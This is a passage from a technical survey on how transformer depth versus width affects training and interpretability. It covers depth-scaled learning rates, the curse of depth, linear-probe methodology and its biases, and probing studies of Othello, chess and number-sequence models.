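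Lazy layers, which learn little during training, could easily be mistaken for an effect of depth on representations. In a 32-layer model, a probe might find nothing in layer 25 that it could not find in layer 20, and many neurons might respond much as they did before training. Someone could wrongly conclude that deep models spread a computation across many layers or have unreadable neurons. To check for this, the experimenter can save a copy of both the deep and the wide model before training and measure how much each layer's features change.

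The effect on loss is easier to measure. At each size, Dey and colleagues compared the best shape with the deepest one they trained, keeping the number of non-embedding parameters about equal.

| Weights in layers | Best shape | Deepest shape | Training tokens per parameter | Extra loss of deepest, width-only μP | Extra loss of deepest, CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 layers, width 512 | 63 layers, width 256 | 200 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
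| 300 million | 24 layers, width 1,024 | 125 layers, width 448 | 200 | 0.086 | 0.054 |
| 1.5 billion | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | 20 | 0.084 | 0.044 |

In the largest models, nearly half of the apparent penalty for extra depth came from poor scaling. In the smallest, only about a seventh did, perhaps because the deepest of them had only 63 layers. The rest of the penalty remained under CompleteP, so very deep, narrow models seem to be worse for other reasons too.

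These results weaken some of the evidence against depth. Dey and colleagues argue that earlier studies of shape, including Kaplan and colleagues' from 2020, did not train deep models as well as they could have. They make the same criticism of a later study by McLeish and colleagues, which reduced the learning rate as 1/√L without the other corrections and concluded that shallower models were best. *The Depth Delusion* is open to the same objection because it used a single peak learning rate.

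### Do wide and narrow networks learn the same features?

If μP trains every width equally well, we might expect networks of different widths to learn the same things. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by varying the width of image networks and transformers under μP. They compared losses, predictions on individual test items, attention patterns and feature kernels. A feature kernel is a table of how similar a layer's vectors are for each pair of inputs, so its size does not depend on the layer's width.

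All of these measures nearly stopped changing above a width of about 128 for CIFAR-5m, a simple image dataset, 512 for the harder ImageNet, and around 4,000 for language modelling on Wikipedia text. The widest TinyStories models are only 1,024 wide, so width may still affect what a language model learns at the sizes used in most comparisons of shape.

Narrow language models matched wide ones early in training but diverged from them later. Averaging the predictions of many narrow networks did not close the gap, so random variation between runs does not fully explain it. Narrow and wide networks also agreed less when they trained repeatedly on the same data, which is common in experiments with small synthetic datasets.

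The theory behind μP also predicts that in a wide enough layer, each neuron behaves like an independent draw from the same distribution. Widening the layer would then add neurons of the same kinds without changing the share that are readable. Vyas and colleagues found that the overall distribution of the neurons' inputs matched across widths, but they did not examine what individual neurons respond to. They also kept depth fixed, so their wider networks were larger.

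*Tensor Programs V* points out that, as width increases, the best hyperparameters stabilize at a much smaller width than the function the network learns. Using good hyperparameters at every width therefore does not guarantee that the networks learn similar representations.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the closest later comparison, gives mixed results. It applied sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations down into many rarely active features, to two language models with 70 and 160 million parameters. One similarity score, based on matching directions in the two sets of features, was moderately high for some layers. Another, based on the pattern of distances between features, was very low. The two models differ in both depth and width, so neither score isolates the effect of width.

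### The curse of depth

Even with a good learning rate, the late layers of a deep transformer may contribute little. Most current language models use pre-normalisation (Pre-LN), which rescales a token's vector to a standard size before each sublayer processes it. The residual stream itself is not rescaled and keeps growing. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) calculates that the stream's variance at the start of training grows in proportion to the number of layers, while each layer's output stays about the same size. If the embedding and every layer each contribute one unit of variance, the first layer supplies half of the variance accumulated so far, but the 32nd only about 3%.

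*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that this growth pushes late layers towards passing their input on almost unchanged. Its best evidence is a comparison of two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied normalisation. In the Pre-LN model, late layers had similar representations and removing one usually did little harm. In the model that normalised after each addition to the stream (Post-LN), this was true of the early layers instead. Since both models had the same shape, depth alone cannot explain which layers contributed little.

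Tuning the learning rate does not solve this. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) tuned it separately for models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%. From the 12-layer to the 32-layer model, the number of ineffective layers rose from 0 to 14, but the number of effective layers also rose, from 12 to 18. Width stayed fixed, so the deepest model had about 2.6 times as many parameters as the shallowest. The paper gives the share of effective layers in the 12-layer model as 75% in the text but 100% in a table.

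Sun, Song and colleagues propose a fix called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to each sublayer by 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the layer's position. In their 130-million-parameter model, it kept the variance in the last layer to about 25, compared with up to 175 without it. The perplexities they report correspond to a drop in loss of about 0.04 at that size and 0.08 at 1 billion parameters. These drops are as large as many of the differences in loss between shapes.

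Their comparison with other fixes is less convincing because they used one learning rate for every method at a given size. At 1 billion parameters, Post-LN and two of its variants failed to train, and a different rate might have suited those three better.

Other researchers have found problems with LayerNorm Scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not increase the use of late layers, but that adding layers gradually during training did. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tuned the learning rate for every method at every depth and found that LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256. A lower loss in a model of moderate depth therefore does not establish that the model uses its late layers more.

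Muhtar and colleagues recommend making the network sparser, for example by using stronger weight decay or sharing keys and values between attention heads. *Peri-LN* (2025) changes where normalisation takes place, and *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces normalisation with a function whose output cannot exceed a fixed size. None of these proposals is a standard solution yet.

The growth affects a 32-layer model far more than a 2-layer one, so it matters when comparing shapes. An experimenter could train both shapes with Pre-LN and again with one of the fixes. If the deep model's late layers are redundant only under Pre-LN, the normalisation is responsible, and a claim about depth in general would be wrong.

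### Choosing when to compare

The result can also depend on the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training. The simplest approach is to compare both shapes after the same number of tokens, which also gives them the same data. But one shape can learn more slowly than the other, as the one-layer models did with number sequences, so it may just be at an earlier stage of the same development.

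Comparing at equal loss avoids this but has the drawbacks described in the previous section. The learning rate schedule also complicates the comparison. Learning rates usually fall to near zero by the end of a run, and a model's loss drops as this happens, so a checkpoint from the middle of one run is not equivalent to the final model from another. The experimenter would need a shorter run with its own full schedule.

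It is more informative to save checkpoints throughout both runs and plot the interpretability measure against loss. Suppose that after 1 billion tokens, a probe for some property is 90% accurate on the deep model and 80% accurate on the wide one, which has a higher loss. If the probe's accuracy on the wide model reaches 90% once that model's loss falls to the level the deep model had at 1 billion tokens, shape has only changed the speed of learning. If the accuracy is still 80%, the two shapes represent the property differently even when they predict equally well.

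Comparing models at a single early checkpoint can reverse their final ranking. Sun, Song and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model with LayerNorm Scaling learned slightly more slowly than the standard model at first, but finished with a lower loss (2.50 versus 2.69).

### How many runs each shape needs

A random seed usually sets both a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two runs of the same shape with different seeds produce different models.

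An experimenter needs about 16σ²/δ² runs of each shape to have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 is the cutoff for a 5% test, the 0.84 gives the 80% power, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both shapes' averages.

If probe accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, detecting a 1-point difference takes 4 runs per shape, and detecting a 0.5-point difference takes 16. Four runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so in practice detecting a 1-point difference takes five or six runs per shape.

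Narrow models may need more runs. Vyas and colleagues found that the variance in a network's output due to its starting weights is inversely proportional to its width. If probe scores follow the same pattern, a model with a quarter of the width has four times the variance, or a σ of 1 point instead of 0.5. Detecting a 1-point difference then takes 10 runs per shape instead of 4, using the average of the two variances. Training more probes on the same model does not replace these runs, because it only measures that one model more precisely.

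Few published comparisons use this many seeds. *Tensor Programs V* averaged many of its results over five seeds but used only one for its largest test of width, and *LayerRoPE* used two for most depths. With two seeds per shape, a difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard deviation between seeds to be detectable with 80% power. Courneya and Ly's single runs of a deep and a wide model differed in loss by 0.012. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.01, detecting that difference with 80% power would have taken about 11 runs of each shape.

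## Measuring what can be read from each layer

A linear probe gives every layer an accuracy score. These scores are hard to compare between a deep model and a wide one because the probe is itself a trained classifier, and the model's shape changes both how many weights the probe has and how many layers it can be tried on.

### The procedure

The experimenter starts by choosing a property with known labels. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed language models with 6, 12 and 32 layers for relations between words. They took 1,000 pairs for each of four relations, such as synonyms and antonyms, from the lexical database WordNet, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair in three short sentences, which gave 15,000 examples. No word in the test set appeared in the training set, because a probe could otherwise score well by remembering which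 words tend to occur in which relation.

The next step is to freeze the model, run every example through it and record the activations at each layer. The experimenter can record one token's vector or, as Diera and Scherp did, average the vectors of all the tokens. The average includes information from every token even before the first layer, so it can hide how attention moves information between tokens. This matters when one model has far more attention layers than the other.

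The experimenter then rescales each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using only the training examples, and fits a logistic regression. The regression computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the vector's d numbers and turns the scores into probabilities. A penalty on the squared weights (regularisation) discourages the probe from fitting noise. The same penalty constrains the probe less in a wider model. If a wide layer holds four copies of a signal, the probe can produce the same score with a quarter of the total squared weight. The penalty therefore needs tuning for each layer, on examples outside the test set.

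Finally, the experimenter measures accuracy on the test examples and repeats the procedure for each layer and each separately trained copy of the model. Diera and Scherp compute 95% confidence intervals for their scores by resampling the test set, which accounts for variation from the choice of test examples but not from differences between training runs.

### A wider layer gives the probe more freedom

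A linear probe that sorts words into 45 parts of speech needs 45 × 512 = 23,040 weights at width 512 but only 5,760 at width 128. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how the number of dimensions affects what a linear classifier can fit. If p points in d dimensions are in general position (any d of them are linearly independent), there are 2^p ways to give each point one of two labels. A linear classifier through the origin can separate 2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d−1)] of these labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When p = 2d, the bracket contains half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so the classifier can fit exactly half of all labellings. That happens at 1,024 points for width 512 and at 512 points for width 256.

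The share of labellings a probe can fit drops abruptly around this threshold. A probe at width 256 can fit about 99% of labellings of 461 points but under 2% of labellings of 563, according to the large-d approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes. With 800 training examples, a probe at width 512 can fit almost any random labelling perfectly, while a probe at width 256 can fit almost none.

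Cover's result is about fitting the training data. Labels assigned at random to each example can't carry over to new examples, so the probe's extra freedom does not by itself raise test accuracy, and may lower it when there are few examples. But a probe can score well on the test set by using regularities that recur there but aren't the property of interest, such as the identity of a word. Real activations also tend to occupy fewer dimensions than the layer has, which lowers Cover's threshold.

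### Control tasks and untrained models

A probe can learn that "walk" is a verb without using any information about its role in the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising words in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever it occurred, and trained the probe to predict these tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

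Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so accuracy on real tags rose by 0.1 points while selectivity fell to 4.5. Restricting the linear probe to ten directions in the layer lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points and raised its selectivity to 33.0. This is a simple way to limit a probe on a wide layer, although each direction still has one weight per dimension of the layer.

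Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes. Running one at every layer of both models doubles the number of probes to train. Designing one for a small synthetic task also takes some thought. The lamp example has only two tokens, so labeling each token at random would be trivial. The experimenter could instead give a random label to each of the 256 possible patterns of the last eight tokens.

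However, accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. This complicates comparisons between models of different shapes, because layers near the embeddings usually preserve word identity well. Every layer of a two-layer model is near the embeddings, so its low selectivity might have nothing to do with its width.

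*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is too unlike language. In such a task, "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and the best possible probe would memorise the words it had seen and guess the most common tag for the rest. The choice of score also affects how probes rank. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the ranking by accuracy was very different from the ranking by cross-entropy, which also takes the probe's confidence into account. Even under the same criterion, the rank correlations between the two were only 0.06 to 0.18.

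Another baseline is an untrained model of the same shape. Its layers mix information between words at random, which is often enough for a probe to do well. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network above ELMo's trained embeddings, only 0.3 points less than on ELMo's second layer. Keeping the trained embeddings is useful when shapes differ, because models matched on non-embedding parameters have embedding tables of different sizes. This baseline shows how much of a score the table accounts for. It requires no further model training, but the experimenter has to fit every probe again, preferably for several random initialisations.

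### Counting the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations, as well as how accurately it does so. Suppose two people both have the activations but only one has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the one with the labels must send so that the other can reconstruct them.

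One way to calculate the description length is the online code. The sender transmits the first small block of labels without a probe, which takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits per label if there are 45 possible tags. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label takes 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and 6.6 bits if the probe gave it 0.01. After each block, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and they continue until no labels remain. If the activations represent the property in a simple, regular way, the probe learns it from few examples and the total number of bits is small.

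Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled with each block. This takes ten probes, but together they train on about as many examples as one probe trained on the full set, so the extra computation is modest.

In ELMo's embedding layer, a standard probe predicted random tags more accurately (96.3%) than real ones (93.7%). Description length gave the opposite and more sensible result, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. It was also more stable across random seeds. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%), but their description lengths differed clearly with both seeds.

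When two models differ in shape, description length penalizes the wider layer for its extra dimensions, because a probe with more weights usually needs more examples. This keeps the extra dimensions from being an automatic advantage, but it also penalizes a wide layer that contains the property in a form that just takes more labels to find. Both models have to be probed on the same examples, because description length depends on the size of the dataset.

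These measures can rank layers differently. All the rows in the table are results from probing ELMo for parts of speech. The first two rows come from Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, and the last two from a nonlinear probe that Voita and Titov trained on a larger dataset. The two studies also built their untrained layers differently.

| Measure | Untrained layers | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
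| Accuracy, linear probe | 96.3% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 20.6 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Accuracy, nonlinear probe | 95.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Description length (lower is better) | 294 kilobits | 192 kilobits | 216 kilobits |

Selectivity favours the second layer, while the other measures favour the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help with both the real and the random tags. Better accuracy on the random tags lowers a layer's selectivity but does not worsen its description length. The same disagreement could arise between a shallow model and a deep one, so the experimenter should choose the main measure before seeing the results.

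### Giving both probes the same dimension

A more direct remedy is to project the wider model's activations down to the narrower model's width. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, so it can discard a property that lies in a direction with little variation. A random projection doesn't favor high-variance directions, but it also loses information. Suppose two classes differ along one direction in 512 dimensions, with equal noise in every direction, and a probe separates them with 97.7% accuracy. A random projection to 128 dimensions keeps on average a quarter of the squared distance between the classes, which halves the distance relative to the noise and lowers accuracy to about 84%.

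The projection puts the wide model at a disadvantage. If the wide model still scores higher afterwards, the probe's extra dimensions can't be the reason. If it scores higher only before the projection, the result is ambiguous, because the wide model may really have spread the information over more dimensions. Reporting both scores shows which case applies.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* tested dimension as an explanation in another way. In its vision models, probes scored highest on the MLP's activations in 65% of 270 combinations of model and dataset. These vectors are usually longer than those in the residual stream, which might have explained the higher scores, so the study compared them with the same MLP's values just before the nonlinear function, which have the same length. In all four model families, the earlier values scored below the residual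 stream on average and the activations scored above it. For the supervised vision transformer, the averages were 64.3% for the earlier values, 66.0% for the residual stream and 68.2% for the activations.

The study concludes that dimension alone can't explain the gain, but its test is weaker than it looks. The values before the nonlinear function are a linear transformation of a d-dimensional vector, so they occupy at most d dimensions, apart from a constant offset, no matter how many values there are. A linear probe therefore gains no freedom in Cover's sense. The nonlinear function removes that limit. A better control would expand the residual stream to the same length with random weights and a nonlinear function, then probe the result.

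The probe's site can affect accuracy even when the dimension stays the same. The study tested nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 classification tasks. Moving the probe from the end of the last layer to the residual stream at 60% depth raised accuracy by about 0.5 points on average. Probing the normalised stream just before the MLP at that depth raised it by 2.4 points. Normalisation rescales each token's vector before the averaging, which may stop a few tokens with very large vectors from dominating the mean. The raw stream grows with depth in Pre-LN models, so an experimenter who probes only the raw stream could mistake the effect of that growth for an effect of shape. Probing both sites in both models would reveal this but would require twice as many probes.

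### A deeper model has more layers to choose from

Papers often report the accuracy of a model's best layer, which tends to favor deeper models. Each layer's score includes some random error, and the highest score is likely to be inflated more when there are more layers to choose from. The expected maximum of 2 independent standard normal variables is 0.56, and of 32 it is 2.07. If all layers are equally accurate and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score will be too high by an average of 0.28 points in a 2-layer model and 1.04 points in a 32-layer model, giving the deeper model an advantage of about 0.75 points by chance.

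The real bias is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and the experimenter tests them on the same examples. If the sampling errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the expected maximum error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the deep model's advantage from this bias falls to 0.38 points.

Diera and Scherp's results have the pattern we would expect. Averaged over the four relations, the best layer beat the mean of all layers by about 3 points in the 6-layer model, 4.5 in the 12-layer model and 5.5 in the 32-layer model. Based on their confidence intervals, chance could explain at most about half of these gaps, even if the layers were independent. The rest presumably reflects real differences between layers. The deepest model is also more than 60 times as large as the other two, so the trend is not evidence about depth.

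Searching over sites within each layer makes the problem worse. With eight sites per layer, as in the module-by-module study, a 2-layer model has 16 places to probe and a 32-layer model has 256, with expected maxima of about 1.8 and 2.8. The study reports its best-site results as "oracle" gains because finding them requires the test scores. For language models, always probing the normalised stream at 60% depth captured 86% of the oracle gain. But that site was chosen using the same models' results on the same tasks, so the figure would probably be lower for new models or tasks.

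Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its accuracy on another keeps a layer that scored well by chance from inflating the result. This uses up some of the labelled data, and with a small selection set the chosen layer may not be the best one. A 32-layer model may still contain a better layer simply because it has more intermediate stages, and whether that should count depends on the question. Someone who wants to monitor a model for a property can use whichever layer works best. To compare typical layers instead, an experimenter can probe both models at the same small number of positions, fixed in advance.

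### Layer 4 or halfway?

Suppose a probe is 85% accurate at layer 4 of an 8-layer model. In a 32-layer model of the same size, it is 70% accurate at layer 4 and 92% at layer 16. The shallow model is then 15 points ahead if we compare the two at layer 4, but 7 points behind if we compare them at their halfway points.

Absolute depth counts the sequential steps a model has taken, so it suits questions such as whether four layers are enough to work out a sentence's subject. Relative depth measures the fraction of a model's layers completed. When the models have equal non-embedding size and all their layers are alike, it also measures the share of the weights used so far. On the ladder described earlier, the 8-layer model has used 3.15 million weights by layer 4. The 32-layer model has used only 0.79 million by layer 4 and reaches 3.15 million at layer 16.

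Relative depth becomes unreliable in very shallow models. Dividing a layer's position by the number of layers puts the first layer of a 2-layer model at 50%. Diera and Scherp number the layers from 0 and divide by L − 1, which puts it at 0%. The module-by-module study uses a similar rule and rounds down, so in a 2-layer model its 60% site would be the first layer. Plotting accuracy against both absolute and relative depth, and stating the rule used, would address this. It takes only extra space, but the results may not favor a single model.

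### Summarising the whole curve

Plotting accuracy at every layer avoids having to choose one. Diera and Scherp summarise such a curve by its mean, its peak, the depth of the peak and its centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

centre of mass = (sum of l × a_l) / (sum of a_l)

Here l is the layer's number, starting from 0, and a_l is the probe's accuracy at that layer. Dividing by L − 1 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

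Averaging scores across layers avoids favouring a deep model for having more layers to pick from, but the average includes early layers, where a deep model may have done little of its processing. The position of the highest-scoring layer can shift a lot when several layers have nearly equal scores, and Diera and Scherp found wide confidence intervals for it.

The centre of mass is steadier, partly because it changes little even when accuracy differs greatly between layers. If accuracy in a 32-layer model rises in a straight line from 50% (chance for two equally common labels) to 100%, the centre of mass is only 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a flat curve. Diera and Scherp found values near 0.5 for every relation and model and concluded that most of the signal sits in the middle layers, but equal accuracy at every layer would produce the same value.

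The number of layers also affects the centre of mass. A 2-layer model with accuracies of 50% and 100% has a centre of mass of 0.67, although its curve starts and ends at the same values as the 32-layer model's. Subtracting chance, or an untrained model's accuracy, makes the measure more sensitive but increases this discrepancy, and makes the measure unstable if little accuracy is left. For models with very different depths, comparing the curves themselves is safer than comparing any of these summaries.

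### Decodable is not the same as used

Even with these corrections, probing doesn't show that the model uses the information a probe detects. Showing that requires a causal intervention, and researchers can use the probe to help choose what to edit.

Suppose a probe can tell whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Its weights define a direction in the activations. The experimenter pushes the activations along that direction until the probe's answer changes from plural to singular, then runs the remaining layers. If the model relies on this information, it should now give "is" a higher probability and "are" a lower one. An edit of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect. Researchers have made similar edits in transformers that play Othello.

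To test whether a model uses a feature, the experimenter has to edit the feature and measure the effect on the model's output. Diera and Scherp edited sparse autoencoder features in two ways. They removed a relation's features from examples of that relation to test whether the features were necessary, and added them to unrelated word pairs to test whether they were sufficient. But they measured changes in the probe's answer, not in the model's predictions, so their results show which features the probe depends on. They say explicitly that they do not claim an effect on predictions.

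In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) replaced one layer's effect with an approximation that processes each token separately, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in the output. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, larger approximation errors went with larger changes in the output, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was only 0.32. The size of a change inside a model therefore does not reliably indicate its effect on the predictions.

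A model's shape also distorts causal tests. A random direction overlaps more with any given feature in a narrow model. The average squared overlap is 1/128 at width 128 and 1/512 at width 512, so each model needs its own random edits for comparison. After an edit halfway through, a 32-layer model has 16 layers left to recover the lost information from other tokens or from a second copy, while a 2-layer model has one. A weak effect in the deep model may therefore mean that later layers recovered the information. Repeating the edit at every later layer prevents this recovery but disturbs the model more, which makes comparison with random edits even more important.

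## What probes find as small transformers get deeper

Board games suit probing because a list of moves determines the position of every piece. A transformer trained only on such lists never receives the board as input, so it must have computed any information about the board that its activations contain. Researchers have compared models of different depths on Othello and chess.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The disc on a square can therefore change colour many times after it is placed.

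Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained transformers with one to eight layers, and either one or eight heads per layer, on more than 20 million simulated games of random legal moves. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. In their largest model, with eight layers of width 512, probe accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 94.8% at the second, 97.1% at the third and 99.5% at the sixth, then stopped improving. The average number of misclassified squares per board fell from about six at the first layer to about 0.3 at the sixth.

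The choice of labels mattered even more than the layer. When the probe had to classify squares as black, white or empty, its accuracy stayed near 75% at every layer, so these labels would have suggested that depth made no difference. Black and white take turns, so whether "mine" means black depends on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine those two facts. About half the squares are empty over an average game, so a probe that detected empty squares and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 75%.

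Even the smallest model, with one layer and one head, made legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes on the first layer did about equally well in models with one, four and eight layers, so what a probe could read there depended on the layer's absolute position, not on how many layers followed. The attention patterns suggest a reason. Most heads in the first six layers of the largest model attended mainly to one player's moves, and similar heads appeared in a one-layer model. A single step of this attention can show who first filled a square, but working out who holds it now takes more steps because each capture depends on earlier ones.

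Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained another Othello model with eight layers of width 512. Probe accuracy again rose from layer to layer, with both random seeds they tried. Some information seemed to peak earlier, however. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that indicate whether a disc is stable, meaning that no later move can flip it, and found them mostly in layers 2 to 4. These features varied between seeds, and they warn that the features may reflect simpler patterns at the edges and corners.

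Hazineh and colleagues also tested whether their models used the board. They took two possible moves from the same position, gave the model one of them, and edited its activations to match the board that the other would have produced. If the model relies on the board, the edit should make its scores for the next move similar to those it gives after the other move. In the eight-layer model, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, where the probe was most accurate. The edit worked about as well in a model with four layers and one head per layer, but failed in the one-layer model. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the one-layer model contains a decodable board but does not use it.

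The one-layer result may have a simpler explanation. The edit appears to apply to a layer's output, and in a one-layer model only the conversion to scores comes after that. The model's MLP might use board information from the attention heads, but the edit would come too late to affect this. An edit between the attention and the MLP would be a better test.

### Chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models on the same 16 million human chess games, one with 8 layers and one with 16. Both had a width of 512, eight heads per layer, and the same learning rate and number of training steps. The input was the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), one character at a time. Against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, the 8-layer model scored 46% and the 16-layer model 64%, counting a draw as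 half a win.

Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of 12 piece types, six for each side. Other probes predicted whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050.

| Measure | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 50 million |
| Best accuracy on squares | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Best accuracy on squares, untrained model | 75.0% | 74.7% |
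| Best accuracy on player skill | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Best accuracy on player skill, untrained model | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Moves that are legal once a piece is gone, no edit | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Moves that are legal once a piece is gone, with edit | 90.4% | 92.0% |

The deeper model made fewer than half as many errors on squares as the shallower one. Extra layers did not help the untrained models, so the deeper model's advantage comes from training. But Karvonen trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

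Probes decoded the board most accurately at layer 6 of the 8-layer model, but did not reach similar accuracy in the 16-layer model until layer 12. The deeper model took twice as many layers to produce a slightly more accurate board, whereas Karvonen had thought a model might work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. Both layers are three quarters of the way through their models, or 88% and 81% if the paper numbers layers from 0, as it sometimes seems to. Either way, they are much closer in relative than in absolute depth. Player skill was easiest to decode at the final layer of both models.

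For the last two rows of the table, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece and square from the residual stream, without changing the list of moves. If the model uses the board that the probe finds, its next moves should be legal on a board without that piece. About 90% of them were, so both models use the board. The 1.6-point difference between them is weak evidence about depth, because Karvonen chose the strength of the edit and the layers separately for each model.

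In the 8-layer model, Karvonen also edited one layer at a time. The success rate rose from 7.7% at the first layer to 85.5% at the fifth, then fell to 42.5% at the last, barely above the 41.0% without an edit. Edits to a final layer may therefore do very little even in a model that clearly uses the board. This supports the simpler explanation for the one-layer Othello model, whose only layer is its last.

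The models' representation of player skill also affects their moves. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in low-skill games from those in high-skill games and added the difference to the models' activations while they played. On boards that started with 20 random moves, this raised the 8-layer model's score against Stockfish from 15.7% to 31.3% and the 16-layer model's from 16.7% to 43.2%. The deeper model may have gained more because it was already the stronger player.

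### Absolute or relative depth?

Probe results are similar at the same layer number across the Othello models, but at the same relative depth across the chess models. Nobody has tested why, but there are at least three possible explanations.

The Othello and chess findings may describe different parts of the same curve of probe accuracy across layers. The clearest Othello evidence concerns the first layer, which has only one round of attention however many layers follow. The chess evidence concerns the layer where probe accuracy peaks. In either game, models of different depths could have the same probe accuracy at the first layer and then diverge in later layers.

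The games also differ in difficulty. The Othello probe reached 99.5% by layer 6 and had little left to gain. The chess probe was still improving with more layers, perhaps because chess notation leaves so much out that the model keeps using extra layers to refine its board. For example, "Nf3" gives only the square where a knight lands, so the model has to know where the knights were to update the board.

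Finally, training adjusts all the layers together and doesn't reward a model for working out the board state in early layers, so it may spread the computation across all of them. This would explain the chess result. But then first-layer probes should be less accurate in deeper Othello models, and Hazineh and colleagues did not find this.

Training 8-layer and 16-layer models on both games would help separate these explanations. The experimenter could record the number of the layer where the probe first reaches, say, 95% accuracy in each model. If that layer number doubles with depth in chess but stays the same in Othello, the difference comes from the games.

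### A rule that appears in the second layer

Chen and colleagues' number sequences allow a comparison of one-layer and two-layer transformers. Each sequence follows one of two rules. Under the first, each value is the sum of the previous two. Under the second, it is twice the previous value plus three times the one before that. Both rules then take the remainder after division by 127. The input doesn't state which rule applies.

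Chen and colleagues trained probes to identify the rule from two places in each layer: the combined output of the attention heads and the activations of the MLP neurons. The table gives the probes' accuracy averaged over the third to sixteenth values; chance is 50%. The MLPs in these models have eight times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (d), so each layer has about 20d² weights instead of 12d².

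| Model | Weights in layers | Layer 1: attention, MLP | Layer 2: attention, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 256, 2 heads | 1.3 million | 49.4%, 48.7% | – |
| 1 layer, width 512, 4 heads | 5.2 million | 49.0%, 49.3% | – |
| 2 layers, width 256, 2 heads | 2.6 million | 49.2%, 48.4% | 50.2%, 98.4% |
| 2 layers, width 256, 4 heads | 2.6 million | 49.2%, 49.2% | 91.6%, 99.0% |
| 2 layers, width 512, 2 heads | 10.5 million | 49.5%, 49.3% | 89.0%, 97.8% |
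| 2 layers, width 512, 4 heads | 10.5 million | 49.5%, 49.4% | 97.8%, 98.5% |

Size alone can't explain this pattern. The one-layer model of width 512 has twice as many weights in its layers as the two-layer models of width 256, yet its probes stayed at chance.

The number of heads also affected the results. In the two-layer model of width 256 with two heads, the probe failed on the attention output but succeeded on the MLP. With four heads, it succeeded on both. An experimenter who probed only the attention output could mistake an effect of head count for an effect of shape.

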